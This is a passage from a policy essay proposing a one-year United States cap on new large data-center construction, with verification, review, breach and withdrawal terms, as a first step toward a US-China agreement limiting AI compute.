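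A deal would also save money and reduce the danger of war or a catastrophic accident, so each government might accept a somewhat worse ratio to get it. Suppose each would tolerate a ratio worse than it expects by a factor of k. Washington would accept R of at least 10/k, and Beijing would accept R of at most 4k. The two overlap if

4k ≥ 10/k, or k ≥ √2.5 ≈ 1.58.

Both would then accept a ratio of about 6.3, which is 37 percent lower than Washington expected and 58 percent higher than Beijing expected. Neither government has said anything that suggests it values a deal that much.

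They would also have trouble choosing a value for R. Existing stocks would give 5.4, parity 1, and equal compute per person about 0.25, because China has roughly four times as many people. Plan A would also limit robots, where the interests are reversed because China leads. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, there is no natural point of agreement on robots, because a limit per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to starting from existing numbers. A package covering both compute and robots might give each country something, but the review warns that negotiations over robots could delay the rest.

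A permanent ratio is therefore a poor place to start. Both governments would find it easier to accept a short-term limit that delays some construction and leaves the long-term balance undecided.

### A first commitment for one year

The draft below is for the United States, because it has more compute and what its companies build is easier to observe. A president would need an act of Congress to enforce the cap fully. Until then, the five companies that own most of the compute could sign matching pledges, though the Chinese government would rightly consider these less reliable.

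| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Megawatts of new data-center construction started, at sites above 50 megawatts |
| Baseline | Megawatts started in the 12 months before the announcement |
| Rate | No more than 80 percent of the baseline |
| Duration | 12 months, ending automatically unless renewed |
| Published data | A quarterly list of new sites, and one declaration of total AI compute |
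| Review | A joint meeting in the ninth month |
| Response to a breach | A question, an answer within 30 days, a site visit, then an equal increase by the rival |
| Withdrawal | Three months' notice, with no extra construction in the meantime |

Construction starts are a poor measure of compute, but a rival can count them without inspectors. A limit on them should cover all large data centers, because the governments would otherwise argue over which ones were for AI. It should include new buildings at existing sites, and it should count neighboring sites together if they share an owner or a power supply. Otherwise a company could split one large project into several of 49 megawatts to stay under the size threshold. The limit leaves out smaller sites, converted buildings and better chips, so it can only be a first step.

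The baseline would be the previous year's construction starts. These are already visible in satellite archives and permit records, so companies couldn't raise the baseline by rushing to build after the announcement. Projects already under construction could continue, so American compute would keep growing during the year. The government should say this at the outset to avoid looking dishonest later.

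**Rate.** If companies had started 10 gigawatts last year and planned 14 for the next, a cap 20 percent below last year's rate would let them start 8. Delaying the other 6 by a year would eventually cost their owners about $33 billion by the central estimate given earlier. A cut is also easier to detect than an increase that is smaller than planned. Suppose an analyst misjudges each of 50 equally large sites by about 40 percent, some too high and others too low. The errors would mostly cancel, leaving the total wrong by about 6 percent, so a fall of 20 percent should stand out. A shortage could cause the same fall, so the government should also publish the applications it turned down.

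Large data centers take more than a year to build, so a one-year limit would barely change how many chips were running when it expired. If China didn't respond, the United States would have lost little of its lead. That makes the offer safe but also weak evidence of restraint, and a very suspicious rival may not change its view. The main purpose of the first year is to find out whether China will reciprocate.

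The published list of new sites should give each one's location, owner, planned megawatts and construction date, so that a rival can check it against satellite images. The declaration should give the combined total processing performance (TPP) of all delivered AI chips in the country, along with the capacity its companies own or rent abroad. These figures would be the baseline for a later cap on compute itself. If Beijing made the first offer, its declaration would be more useful than the cut, because outside estimates of China's compute differ by a factor of four.

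A review meeting in the ninth month would leave three months to decide on renewal. The dialogue that the United States and China set up in September would be a natural place for it. The United States should renew the full limit only if China has published the same data and agreed to cut its own new construction by 20 percent. If China has published the data but has not agreed to the cut, the United States could renew for six months, to acknowledge that step without rewarding inaction for long. If both countries' declarations are complete, a cap on total TPP could replace the construction limit.

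**Response to a breach.** A satellite image may show a breach, a mistake in the list or a company acting without permission, so the state should have 30 days to explain before its rival asks to send someone to the site. The state could correct a breach by stopping the work or subtracting the excess megawatts from its next allowance. If it refused, a rival that had accepted the same limit could start building the same number of extra megawatts, but no more. Both sides would know in advance what would follow a failed explanation, and one disputed building wouldn't end the whole arrangement.

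**Withdrawal.** New START also required three months' notice. The withdrawing state couldn't begin extra construction during that time, and a large site takes more than a year to finish, so its rival would have at least 15 months before the new chips ran. A later cap on total compute would need a longer notice period, perhaps six months, because a state can install stored chips within weeks.
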